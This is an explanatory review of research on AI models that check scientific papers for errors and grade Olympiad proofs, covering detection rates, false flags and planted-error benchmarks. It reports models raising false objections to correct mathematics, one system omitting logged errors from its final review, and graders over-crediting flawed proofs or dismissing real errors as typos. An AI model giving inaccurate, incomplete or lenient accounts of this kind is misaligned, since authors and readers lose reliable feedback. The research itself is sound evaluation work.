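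o3 objected to the way the authors had stated the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a result that connects modular forms with the topology of certain spaces. The authors had stated it correctly, but in a form that seldom appears online, and seeing that the two forms agree requires an understanding of several fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a reasonable calculation but relied on a false claim about one of the quantities in it. Son and colleagues compare this to a student who has misremembered a fact.

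The results for a second mathematics paper depended heavily on the text extraction. In the first attempt, the software lost some complex conjugate marks, and both models reported the damaged formulas as errors, much as GPT-5.4 did with the missing square root in Montevideo. With better text, o3 reported no errors, missing that one theorem depended on an assumption the authors had introduced by accident. Gemini flagged an unproved assumption in the same theorem. Son and colleagues considered this fair feedback on the writing but did not count it as finding an error.

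The known errors in the materials science papers were easier, mostly mislabelled samples and a wrong caption. o3 instead flagged one paper as contradictory because it gave the concentration of an acid as 0.006–0.016 M in one place and 0.2 M in another. The smaller numbers were for the final mixture, and the larger one was for the acid before the chemists added it. Diluting a 0.2 M solution between 12 and 33 times gives the smaller numbers, but the paper doesn't show this step.

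In a study of polymer films, both models objected to a correct value for the work of adhesion, which measures how strongly a liquid sticks to a surface:

*W* = γ(1 + cos θ),

where γ is the liquid's surface tension and θ is the angle at which a drop meets the surface. o3 used θ = 62.1° and the surface tension of water, about 72.8 mJ/m², and got roughly 106 mJ/m² instead of the 74.2 in the paper. But the angle belonged to a different liquid, diiodomethane, whose surface tension is about 50.8 mJ/m². That gives 50.8 × 1.468 = 74.6, close to the published value. Gemini arrived at almost the same wrong number, so a second model's agreement would not have protected a reader from this false positive.

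In these case studies, Son and colleagues found only one correct flag that was missing from their list of errors. Gemini had flagged a surface area given in square centimetres per gram that should have been in square metres per gram, a 10,000-fold difference. They took the lack of other such cases as a sign that real errors missing from the list were very rare, which would justify counting all other unlisted flags as false.

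Their own examples suggest that the rule was too strict. In the study of polymer films, Gemini flagged an energy that had "decreased" from 0.116 to 1.03 electronvolts. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, although the extraction software could have introduced it. Another paper's thesis was that human carbon dioxide emissions have a negligible effect on the climate. o3 found its known error, a base-10 logarithm where the formula needed a natural one, which made the warming effect 2.3 times too small. It also flagged a confusion between the few years that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air and the much longer time that a raised concentration takes to fall. Climate scientists commonly make this objection to such arguments, but it counted as a false positive. The true share of valid flags was therefore higher than 6.1%, though the case studies leave little doubt that most of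 the flags were wrong.

### How Google's tool checks a paper

Jayaram and colleagues designed the Paper Assistant Tool to get the benefit of repeated attempts without accumulating false flags. They also wanted to avoid a limit of single calls. Checking a proof takes a lot of written reasoning, and a model that checks a whole paper at once can run out of space for it. Independent calls do not solve this, because they may all focus on the same pages.

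The tool works in four steps:

1. A model divides the paper into segments, each a set of pages with a common theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive, so a theorem on page 4 can go with its proof in the appendix.
2. The same model gives each segment a computing budget (light, medium or high) according to how dense and complex it is.
3. Reviewing models check the segments, with the full paper available as context. They use Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them, or another of Google's systems of this kind.
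4. A final model merges the reports, removes repeated flags, and uses Google Search to catch inventions such as papers or theorems that do not exist.

The search in the last step can confirm that a theorem exists, but it usually can't determine whether a new step in a proof is valid. So it probably does little to protect authors from false objections to their own arguments.

Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on SPOT's equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%). The tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). With so few errors, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 38 to 72% for the single call and 74 to 96% for the tool.

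It is unclear how much of the gain came from the tool's design and how much from the extra computing. Jayaram and colleagues criticise the obvious alternative, several independent calls, but did not report a comparison with it. On SPOT's equation errors, o3's detection rate had risen from 33.6% to 67.5% with four ordinary attempts, a gain about as large as the tool's. The argument for the more elaborate design is that it should produce fewer false flags, but the test did not measure them.

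The test's answers were also public. SPOT had been online for about a year, and authors who withdraw a preprint often state the reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have learned some of the answers in training, but that would have helped the single call as well as the tool. Web search could have helped only the tool, and Jayaram and colleagues don't mention any step to keep it from finding the withdrawal notices.

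### A counterexample in operator spaces

In one of the 26 papers, by David Blecher, the tool found an error that a single call missed. In an operator space, a norm measures the size of each element and of every matrix whose entries are elements of the space. A map is contractive if it never increases the norm of an element, and completely contractive if applying it to each entry of a matrix also never increases the matrix's norm, whatever the matrix's dimensions. The paper relied on a claim of complete contractivity for real-linear maps between complex minimal operator spaces, which have the smallest possible matrix norms. The single call accepted this claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample, and the main theorem failed without the claim.

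The mistake is an easy one to make, because every contractive complex-linear map into a minimal operator space is completely contractive. Jayaram and colleagues do not print the tool's counterexample, but it is possible to show by hand how the claim can fail for real-linear maps. Take pairs of complex numbers (*z*, *w*), let the size of a pair be the larger of |*z*| and |*w*|, and consider the map

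*f*(*z*, *w*) = (Re *z* + *i* Re *w*)/√2,

where Re means the real part. The size of the result is √((Re *z*)² + (Re *w*)²)/√2, which is never more than the larger of |*z*| and |*w*|. So *f* is contractive.

We can replace *z* with the 2 × 2 identity matrix *I*, and *w* with the matrix *J* that rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Both have norm 1. Applying *f* to each entry gives (*I* + *iJ*)/√2. The matrix *I* + *iJ* has eigenvalues 0 and 2, so its norm is 2. The result therefore has norm 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, so the map enlarges this pair of matrices even though it never enlarges a pair of numbers.

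A counterexample is much more useful to an author than just a statement that a step is wrong, because the author can check it without following the model's reasoning. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports the results of AI searches for counterexamples in recent mathematics preprints. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking, and another 30.5% had an error with a simple repair. Among 137 papers from August and September, these shares were 1.46% and 16.1%.

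Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which might explain the fall. But the 1.46% is only two papers, and the two groups of papers may differ in other ways.

### Why 21.1% and 89.7% are not comparable

Almost everything about the test changed between the two headline results. The rise from missing most errors to finding nearly all of them in about a year may therefore not be due to better AI systems alone.

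| | SPOT, May 2025 | Paper Assistant Tool, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | 91 of six types | 29 in equations and proofs |
| Duplicated figures among them | 27 | None |
| System | One call to o3 | Many coordinated calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What counts as finding an error | The right location and a matching description | A logically equivalent description |
| Detection rate | 21.1% | 89.7% |
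| Precision | 6.1% | Not reported |

Jayaram and colleagues list the 21.1% in a table whose title refers only to equation and proof errors, but it is o3's score on all 91 errors. Of the equation errors, o3 found about a third in one attempt and about two-thirds in four. When they warn against comparing the scores, Jayaram and colleagues mention the new grader but not the different selection of errors.

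The effect of the new grader is hard to estimate. Jayaram and colleagues describe the old grader as demanding exact keyword matches, whereas Son and colleagues say it compared locations first and then had GPT-4.1 compare the descriptions. The old grader was stricter on either account. A model that correctly explained an error but located it in a corollary instead of the lemma before it could have received no credit. One of the tool's developers checked every grade the new grader gave, which should have caught careless matches, although an outside checker would have been more convincing.

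The fairest comparison is therefore between 55.2% and 89.7%, which were at least measured on the same errors, with the same grader and underlying model. The 55.2% result also suggests that a single call to a 2026 model was better at finding errors in proofs than o3 was. Neither result measures how well models find errors in figures.

The missing precision could have been measured. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined all 316 flags that an AI checker had raised in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. Much of the difference from o3's 6.1% is probably because a flag counted as correct here if it identified any genuine mistake, however small. The researchers considered 86 of the mistakes more substantive, or 27% of all the flags. A similar check of the tool's reports on the 26 papers would have shown how many false objections an author had to read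 to find each fatal error.

### The STOC and ICML pilots

The best evidence about the tool's false flags comes from a survey by Jayaram and colleagues of authors who used it. Google offered the tool to people submitting papers to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in November 2025 and to ICML in January 2026. It ran once on each paper, and only the authors saw the result. Both pilots used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test.

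| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Number of responses | 124 | 733 |
| Tool found a serious gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |

In the survey, a gap counted as serious if it took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight pages of new or changed technical content to fix. Another had given an invalid proof of a true lemma, and needed a new proof but could keep the result. The survey results do not separate these cases, and nobody independently checked whether the gaps were real, though authors have little reason to spend an hour fixing a sound proof just before a deadline.

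*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory. The survey received 869 responses from about 4,500 papers, and authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to reply. If none of the other papers had a serious gap, the share across all papers would be at most 7%. The retrospective also reports that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, well below the 90.7% in the later paper. Neither source explains the difference.

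Jayaram and colleagues regard the answers about grounding as a strong positive result, but 44% of the STOC respondents did not consider the feedback even mostly grounded. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of respondents found the feedback helpful even though they did not consider it mostly grounded. In *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) suggest a plausible reason, which is that the people receiving the feedback were experts who could easily tell useful comments from invented ones. They also acknowledge that the model sometimes struggled with complex notation and with figures.

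Authors in the two pilots most often complained about wrong or outdated dates, misread PDFs, and false claims that a proof was incorrect. Google says it has dealt with the first two through better search and text extraction, and is still working on the false claims. It attributes them to faulty reasoning and misunderstandings, and considers them a problem for any system based on language models. It has not published how often they occur.

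Google has since made the tool more widely available. The organisers of ICLR 2027 offered it to authors in September 2026, again keeping the feedback out of peer review (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). In October, Google released a public version called Deep Review, after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts (Buntz, 2026, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*). An author who knows a proof well can often dismiss a false objection in minutes, but someone using the tool to judge a stranger's proof may have to work through the argument to find out whether the author or the model is wrong.

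## Finding planted errors in equations, numbers and citations

Tests with planted errors can also measure false objections, which Google did not report. Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewing systems this way. The best systems found most of the errors in equations and numbers, although the same model could find few or many depending on the prompt. Their mathematical objections to unaltered papers were often wrong.

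### The papers and the errors

The 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, were at most 20 pages long and newer than the training data of every model used. Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper. They left one unchanged and put four errors in each of the others: one in the mathematics, one in a number, one in a statement about a cited work, and one "general issue", which could be anything from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total instead of 360.

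A language model proposed each error as a small edit to the paper's source file. These are examples from the astrophysics papers.

| Severity | Mathematics | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | Changing 2 to 4 in Ω² = 1 + 2ξ*M*κ²φ | Changing 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract, while the body still has 0.34 |
| Clear | Replacing a sum over pairs of radio receivers with a product | Changing a run time from 4 to 6 minutes in a sentence about a 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours |
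| Blatant | Writing γ² = 1/√(1 − *v*²) for the relativistic formula γ² = 1/(1 − *v*²) | Changing 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract, while a table lists 14 |

The severity labels are a poor guide to how hard a mathematical error is to find. Excluding two weak systems that found almost nothing, the systems found 47% of the subtle mathematical errors in astrophysics, 40% of the clear ones and 59% of the blatant ones. One "subtle" edit made an infinite sum start at *n* = 0 instead of *n* = 1, although each term is divided by *n*², so writing out the first term reveals a division by zero. The 4 in the first row of the table, however, leaves a formula that looks normal.

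### What the systems found

Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro either an open-ended prompt (one sentence requesting a referee report) or a checking prompt of almost 6,000 words. They also tested both prompts with Claude Code, which lets Claude Opus 4.7 work in several steps, read files and run software. Their own system, Skepthical, combines models from three companies and has separate modules for mathematics, numbers, citations and general issues. Each cell gives the detection rate (%) in astrophysics, then in machine learning.

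| System and prompt | Mathematics | Numbers | Citations | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, open-ended | 74, 78 | 80, 80 | 22, 29 | 67, 69 | 60, 64 |
| GPT-5.5, checking | 76, 91 | 80, 91 | 18, 58 | 73, 84 | 61, 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, open-ended | 33, 40 | 56, 56 | 9, 13 | 49, 67 | 37, 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, checking | 55, 78 | 79, 84 | 21, 58 | 58, 69 | 53, 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, open-ended | 2, 11 | 13, 4 | 4, 0 | 27, 29 | 12, 11 |
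| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking | 45, 62 | 58, 58 | 11, 27 | 36, 58 | 37, 51 |
| Claude Code, open-ended | 19, 24 | 42, 42 | 9, 16 | 44, 56 | 29, 34 |
| Claude Code, checking | 71, 71 | 91, 87 | 27, 60 | 56, 76 | 61, 73 |
| Skepthical | 74, 78 | 80, 91 | 47, 53 | 82, 84 | 71, 77 |

Each field has only about 45 errors of each type, and most of the 95% intervals extend 10 to 15 points in both directions, so small differences in the table mean little. The rates may also be slightly too high. A panel of three models decided whether each review had found each error, and one of the researchers made the same decisions for a single paper without seeing the panel's. They agreed on 127 of 132, and in the other five the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

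None of the 357 errors altered a figure, though a few changed a reference to one. A system could therefore do well on this test without being able to read a graph, which helps explain why these rates are so much higher than the 3.3% for figure-text contradictions.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free website, found 41% of the errors in astrophysics. The two weak systems, small open models that other researchers had trained to review papers, found less than 3% of the errors in either field, including machine learning, the source of much of their training data.

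### The same sentence, three different results

With the open-ended prompt, GPT-5.5 found 49 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in astrophysics and 53 points more in machine learning. Most of the gap comes from mathematics and numbers. In astrophysics, Gemini found only 1 of the 42 mathematical errors with the open-ended prompt, but 19 with the checking prompt. It evidently could find many of these errors but did not check the equations when prompted only for a referee report. GPT-5.5 checked them without being told to, and in astrophysics the checking prompt added almost nothing to its total.

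The checking prompt reduced the gap between the two models to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning. The remaining gap probably reflects a real difference in ability, or at least in how thoroughly the models follow long instructions.

The long prompt names the types of error and explains in detail how to look for them. To separate the effects of naming and explaining, Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a 471-word prompt that only named the four types, with a brief example of each. The next table shows what the short prompt found and, for each prompt, the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly false. All values are percentages, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

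| System | Errors found, short prompt | False flags, open-ended | False flags, short prompt | False flags, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69, 76 | 8.7, 9.2 | 17.1, 21.4 | 3.4, 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53, 66 | 1.0, 5.9 | 19.3, 10.9 | 5.2, 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21, 49 | 7.0, 3.5 | 27.3, 21.4 | 5.6, 22.7 |
| Claude Code | 53, 67 | 7.4, 7.4 | 16.7, 12.0 | 3.5, 6.8 |

Naming the errors in the prompt produced most of the improvement. GPT-5.5 even did better in astrophysics with the short prompt than with the long one, and found 90.5% of the mathematical errors, the highest rate in that field. But a list can also lead a model to overlook errors that are less prominent on it. With the short prompt, Gemini's detection of mathematical errors in astrophysics rose from 2% to 40%, while its detection of general issues fell from 27% to 11%.

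In astrophysics, the short prompt also produced many more false flags than the long one, mostly about mathematics. The long prompt's detailed instructions may therefore have been most useful for preventing bad objections. Alharbi's checking prompt may also have produced false flags that went unnoticed.

### Checking a claim by calculation

Skepthical tests some claims with ordinary software. To check the mathematics, one model picks out the central equations and writes code to test them, and a model from another company compares the code with the paper. Then a computer algebra program, which manipulates symbols by exact rules, tests whether the two sides of each equation are equal. If an equation contains free symbols, the program also substitutes ten random sets of values for them. Another program checks the units.

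The sum that became a product shows how a unit check works. The radio astronomy paper combines *N* signals as

*S* = (1/*N*) Σ *V*ᵢⱼ exp[(2π*i*/λ) **n**·(**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ)].

Here **r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ is the distance and direction between two receivers, in metres, and the wavelength λ is also in metres. The direction **n** has no units, so the metres cancel and the exponent is a pure number, as required. If each signal *V*ᵢⱼ is in janskys, a unit astronomers use for the strength of radio sources, the sum *S* is also in janskys. With the planted product, 12 signals would give janskys to the twelfth power. The software reports this error once the expected unit of *S* is set to janskys.

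A unit check can't detect the 4 that should be a 2, or a flipped sign. It might even miss an edit that Zubeldia and colleagues classify as a "dimensional absurdity". They added 10^*M*∗, which they treat as a mass, to a formula for the logarithm of a galaxy's star formation rate. But *M*∗ is the logarithm of the galaxy's mass in solar masses, so 10^*M*∗ is strictly a ratio of two masses and has no units. Substituting a value exposes the error. For a galaxy of ten billion solar masses, the new term adds ten billion to the logarithm, which gives a star formation rate with about ten billion digits.

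Computer algebra needs something to compare a formula with. At *v* = 0.6, the correct formula for γ² gives 1.56 and the planted one gives 1.25, so a program that has both will detect the error. If the paper merely states the wrong formula and then uses it consistently, every later step will pass. Skepthical then has a model compare the formula with the standard version, so the check is only as reliable as the model's knowledge.

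Errors in numbers are easier to find. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and 780/4 = 195, which fits a speed-up of about 200. The altered time of 6 minutes gives 780/6 = 130, which does not. To avoid testing a number that a model has misread, Skepthical has two models separately extract each number with at least eight words of surrounding text, and keeps only the numbers on which they agree. A third model then reads the number from each quoted passage without being told what the first two found. If all three match, fixed code does the arithmetic.

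These calculations were much more useful for numbers than for mathematics. Zubeldia and colleagues used Claude to trace each error in Skepthical's astrophysics reviews to the module that identified it. The numbers module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found, but the mathematics module identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical ones. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others. Zubeldia and colleagues rightly argue that an executed check is worth more than a model's opinion because anyone can inspect and rerun it, but such checks identified fewer than a quarter of the mathematical errors Skepthical found.

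### Tools that the model did not use

With the long prompt, a single call to the model detected 79% of the planted errors in numbers and 55% of those in mathematics in astrophysics papers. The same model in Claude Code, where it could use tools, detected 91% and 71%. Tools brought no clear improvement in machine learning, where the papers had a median of 5 displayed equations, compared with 12 in astrophysics.

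With the open-ended prompt, Claude Code found fewer errors than the single call in both fields. It had permission to run code, but in the astrophysics reviews it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts of more than one line across 60 copies. At most about a third of the reviews included one, so some of the improvement may have come from working through the paper in more steps. Even with this prompt, it never used the algebra program or downloaded a cited paper, although it could have done both.

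In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) found the same problem with AI agents that write papers. They planted 138 wrong numbers in drafts for agents to revise, and built a check that recalculates each number from the raw data. When they offered the check to their main writing model as an optional tool, as many errors remained as with no check. When the check ran automatically after every edit, no errors remained. But a recalculation can confirm the wrong quantity, for example if the code counts 14 data series where the sentence means the 12 distinct ones.

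Nguyen and Bagci also had models review papers with five wrong numbers each. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the numbers, but quoting a number doesn't always mean that the model had detected the error. The average score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. The errors planted in the data-science projects had a similarly small effect. The failure analysis in *ProReviewer* (2026) also includes errors that the system had recorded in its log but omitted from the final review.

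One system can catch errors that another misses. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the planted errors in numbers and Claude Code with the long prompt found 91%, and the errors they caught were almost uncorrelated. Together they would have missed only about 2%, although someone would have to rule out the false flags from both.

### Errors about cited papers

A statement about another paper can be wrong even if the text is internally consistent. In one subtle example, Zubeldia and colleagues changed 14.3% to 16.5% in a probability quoted from an earlier study. In a clear one, they described something astronomers had observed as a prediction from simulations. In a blatant one, they changed a well-known upper limit on the energy of cosmic-ray protons to a lower limit.

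Skepthical downloads the cited papers and has a model compare them with up to ten of the most important statements, then with up to three more that look suspicious. With this method it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the next best system. Most of the errors it missed were in statements it had never selected for checking.

The lead disappeared in machine learning, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each found 58% of the citation errors from memory alone. Claude classified 14 of the 45 errors there as ones that a reader who knows the field could reject without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. This difference accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement over astrophysics. The models' recall of the machine learning literature also seems to be better, so the lower rate in astrophysics is probably a better guide to their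 performance in other specialised fields.

### False mathematical objections

Most systems raised few clearly false flags on the clean copies. Skepthical raised 3 across the 15 astrophysics papers and 4 across the 15 machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with the open-ended prompt raised 12 across the machine learning papers, an average of less than one per paper.

Mathematical flags were much less reliable than the rest. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematical flags accounted for half of all false flags in each field. Jayaram and colleagues report that models in a single call tend to accept complex mathematical claims without scrutiny. The two findings are compatible, because a model can accept a false theorem and also object to a correct equation.

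The exact percentages may be unreliable because different judges assessed the two types of flag. Three models read the paper and judged the general issues, but they often disagreed, and their verdicts correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags. It had found few of the planted mathematical errors, and if it also fails to recognise a real mistake when a flag points to one, it will have classed some valid objections as false. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand. The 67% may also be based on few flags, because models given the open-ended prompt raised almost none about mathematics and the machine learning papers had few equations.

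Using this module as the judge also favours Skepthical, whose mathematical flags may already have passed similar checks. Skepthical's main advantage over the best single model, GPT-5.5 with the short prompt, is its low rate of false flags. 3 to 4% of Skepthical's flags were clearly false, compared with 17 to 21% of GPT-5.5's, but an independent judge might find a smaller difference. GPT-5.5 found nearly as many errors (69% and 76%, compared with 71% and 77%), and a single call cost roughly 50 cents per paper, compared with $2.41 for Skepthical.

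It would be surprising if the general pattern were wrong, though, since authors who used Google's tool often complained of the same thing.

### Errors that break a paper's main claim

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted harder errors. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the main claims of papers accepted at ICML 2025 and alter the text so that a claim no longer held. They discarded the errors that the model rated as easy, had the same model search for the rest, and discarded any it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors remained. The final set contains 713 errors, including 361 in assumptions, 181 in algorithms or proofs, 97 in the analysis, 42 in the implementation and only 19 in reported results.

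One of the altered papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review each other's work. Its score for matching a reviewer to a paper depends on whether the reviewer bid and on *T*, the similarity between the reviewer's expertise and the paper, from 0 to 1. The original score is *T*/2 without a bid and *T* with one. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid only adds 0.1. For a typical similarity of 0.52, a bid should raise the score from 0.26 to 0.52, more than any reviewer can get without bidding. In the altered version it rises only to 0.36, which a reviewer with a similarity above 0.72 can beat without bidding. Bidding is then much weaker, and the formula no longer supports the paper's claim that colluders can obtain up to 30% of their targets. Both formulas are valid, so a unit check or algebra program would not catch the error, and a reader has to work out how the change affects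 the result.

Each model could list up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 included 39.1% of the planted errors in its lists but ranked only 9.0% first. The other four models included between 20% and 35%. The scoring was generous because a model only had to quote the passage containing the error, not explain what was wrong. In the collusion example, Grok 4 got credit for listing the altered formula sixth out of seven passages.

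These rates are far below those in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, partly because the models were older and partly because the filters removed simple algebraic mistakes and direct contradictions. The filters also removed any errors that the model that planted them could find in one attempt. On a second attempt, GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors it had planted and previously missed, although the scoring was more lenient by then.

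During filtering, both models also had more trouble finding errors in the analysis than in algorithms and proofs. When told that a claim had been broken, Gemini found 61% of the errors it had planted in algorithms and proofs but only 33% of those in the analysis. For GPT-5, the rates were 53% and 34%.

### Formulas compared with other errors

Li and colleagues compared nine types of error in their benchmark, ScholScan, which has 1,800 questions about 715 papers. Each question names a type of error, and usually a section, but not the error itself. In one example, a paper describes splitting a list of *n*_d numbers into parts of *n*_d and 64 numbers, so the parts contain 64 more numbers than the whole. In another, an algorithm repeats a step *T*′ times, but the paper never gives the value of *T*′. A reader can catch the first error by adding up the parts, but has to search the whole paper to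 be sure of the second.

Errors in calculations and formulas were among the hardest to find. GPT-5, given page images, had the best score, 13.8 out of 100. Only language errors had a lower best score. Given extracted text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 on formulas but 56.6 on data handling, which includes mistakes such as tuning a model on its own test data. These scores are not detection rates, because a model that finds the right error but also reports four unrelated ones loses 85% of its score. Li and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to fail by reporting errors that weren't there, so these models' low scores on formulas may partly reflect false reports.

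The overall advantage of extracted text over page images did not extend to formulas. Li and colleagues conclude that images are better for formulas because character recognition flattens the notation. GPT-5's results support this, since it scored 13.8 with images and 4.7 with text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.6 with images and 10.3 with text. The nine models tested on both formats averaged 4.9 on formulas with images and 5.1 with text.

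Showing a model where to look also helped less with formulas than with figures. When Li and colleagues gave a version of Qwen3 only the relevant parts of the papers as text, its average score rose from 17.4 to 24.5, but its score on formulas rose only from 5.6 to 7.4. The right passage may not help much if the extraction software has already damaged the equation in it.

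## Grading proofs and physics solutions

A marker who finds an error in a proof still has to decide how much credit the rest deserves. In a test on Olympiad solutions, the best language models agreed with experts' marks less closely than two experts agreed with each other. Most models marked too generously with a marking scheme and too harshly without one.

### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

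Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each with a reference solution and a 7-point marking scheme. They picked target marks at random and added errors to the reference solutions to match those marks. The errors included logical gaps, theorems applied where their conditions did not hold, and calculation slips. This produced 48 solutions, though six entries in the list of error types read "none", so a few of the solutions may be sound.

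Two experts independently marked all 48 solutions, then agreed on a single mark for each. Their independent marks were identical for 58% of the solutions and within one point of each other for 85%. Twenty models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, then marked the solutions using the reference solution and marking scheme. Fourteen also marked them without either.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

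Exact agreement is a crude measure for marks, because it treats a 6 instead of a 7 as no better than a 0 instead of a 7. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²/49.

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of solutions to which the first marker gave *i* points and the second gave *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if each marker kept the same set of marks but assigned them to solutions at random. The 49 is the square of the largest possible difference and cancels out. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

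Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 1, 6 and 7 points, and a model gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The squared differences are 16, 16, 0 and 0, which average 8. Pairing every expert mark with every model mark gives an average squared difference of 14.5, so κ = 1 − 8/14.5 ≈ 0.45. The rank correlation would be 1 because both sets of marks put the proofs in the same order, even though the model gave the two weakest proofs 4 points more than the expert did.

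The two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76, but this may understate their agreement. The root-mean-square difference between their marks was 1.09 points, and the models' published results imply that the agreed marks had a standard deviation of about 2.3. If each expert's marks were spread that widely, their weighted kappa would be about 0.89. Ospanov and colleagues may have calculated the 0.76 differently, perhaps by averaging over problems. If the comparable figure is nearer 0.89, the models are further behind the experts than they appear.

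### Too generous with a marking scheme, too harsh without

The next table shows the weighted kappa for nine of the models and their average error in points. A positive error means the model gave higher marks than the experts. Each mark is the average of 16 attempts, rounded to a whole number.

| Model | Kappa, with reference and scheme | Average error | Kappa, without | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
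| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.52 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | +1.17 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | +1.92 | 0.43 | −0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

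DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest, at 0.69, when models were given the reference solution and scheme. Without them, GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 0.53. The study used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little, and it did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

One of the paper's appendices describes the errors in reverse, as harsh marking with the scheme and lenient marking without it. This is probably a sign error, because the paper's definition, tables and examples all show most models giving too many points with the scheme.

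### Credit for steps that rest on a mistake

The sixth USAMO problem shows how a marking scheme can mislead a model. Several people each score every cupcake in a circle. Each person could divide the circle into as many groups of neighbouring cupcakes as there are people, with every group worth at least 1 to them. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets cupcakes worth at least 1 to them.

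The reference proof links people to groups of cupcakes and uses Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching everyone to a different group. One flawed solution instead linked a person to a single cupcake if they scored that cupcake at least 1. Someone who scores every cupcake 0.5 would then have no links, although any two cupcakes would satisfy them. The later steps build on these links, so the experts gave the solution 0.

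GPT-5 mini recognised the mistake as fatal without the marking scheme and gave an average of 0.75 points, but with the scheme it gave an average of 5.62. It then withheld the points for setting up the links and noted that the use of Hall's theorem depended on them, but still gave partial credit for the theorem and the step after it. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 listed six major flaws in a solution to the same problem and gave it an average of 0.69 points. With the scheme, it awarded all 7 points in each of its 16 attempts.

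Ospanov and colleagues suggest that a grading scheme leads weaker models to judge each item separately. The items describe a correct proof, so a wrong proof that names the right theorems in the right order seems to match. They say larger models take an early mistake into account when judging later items. But in another example, Gemini 3 Pro noticed the faulty links in a solution to the cupcake problem and still most often gave it 6 points. The researchers chose examples with large errors, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

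Models also excused real errors as slips. In a proof by induction that the experts gave 5 points, Gemini 3 Pro identified an off-by-one index but called it "a minor typographical error" and gave full marks. The error left a gap in the proof because the assumption from the previous step no longer applied. Repeating the grading did not help, as Gemini gave this solution 7 points all 16 times. Its 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions in the set.

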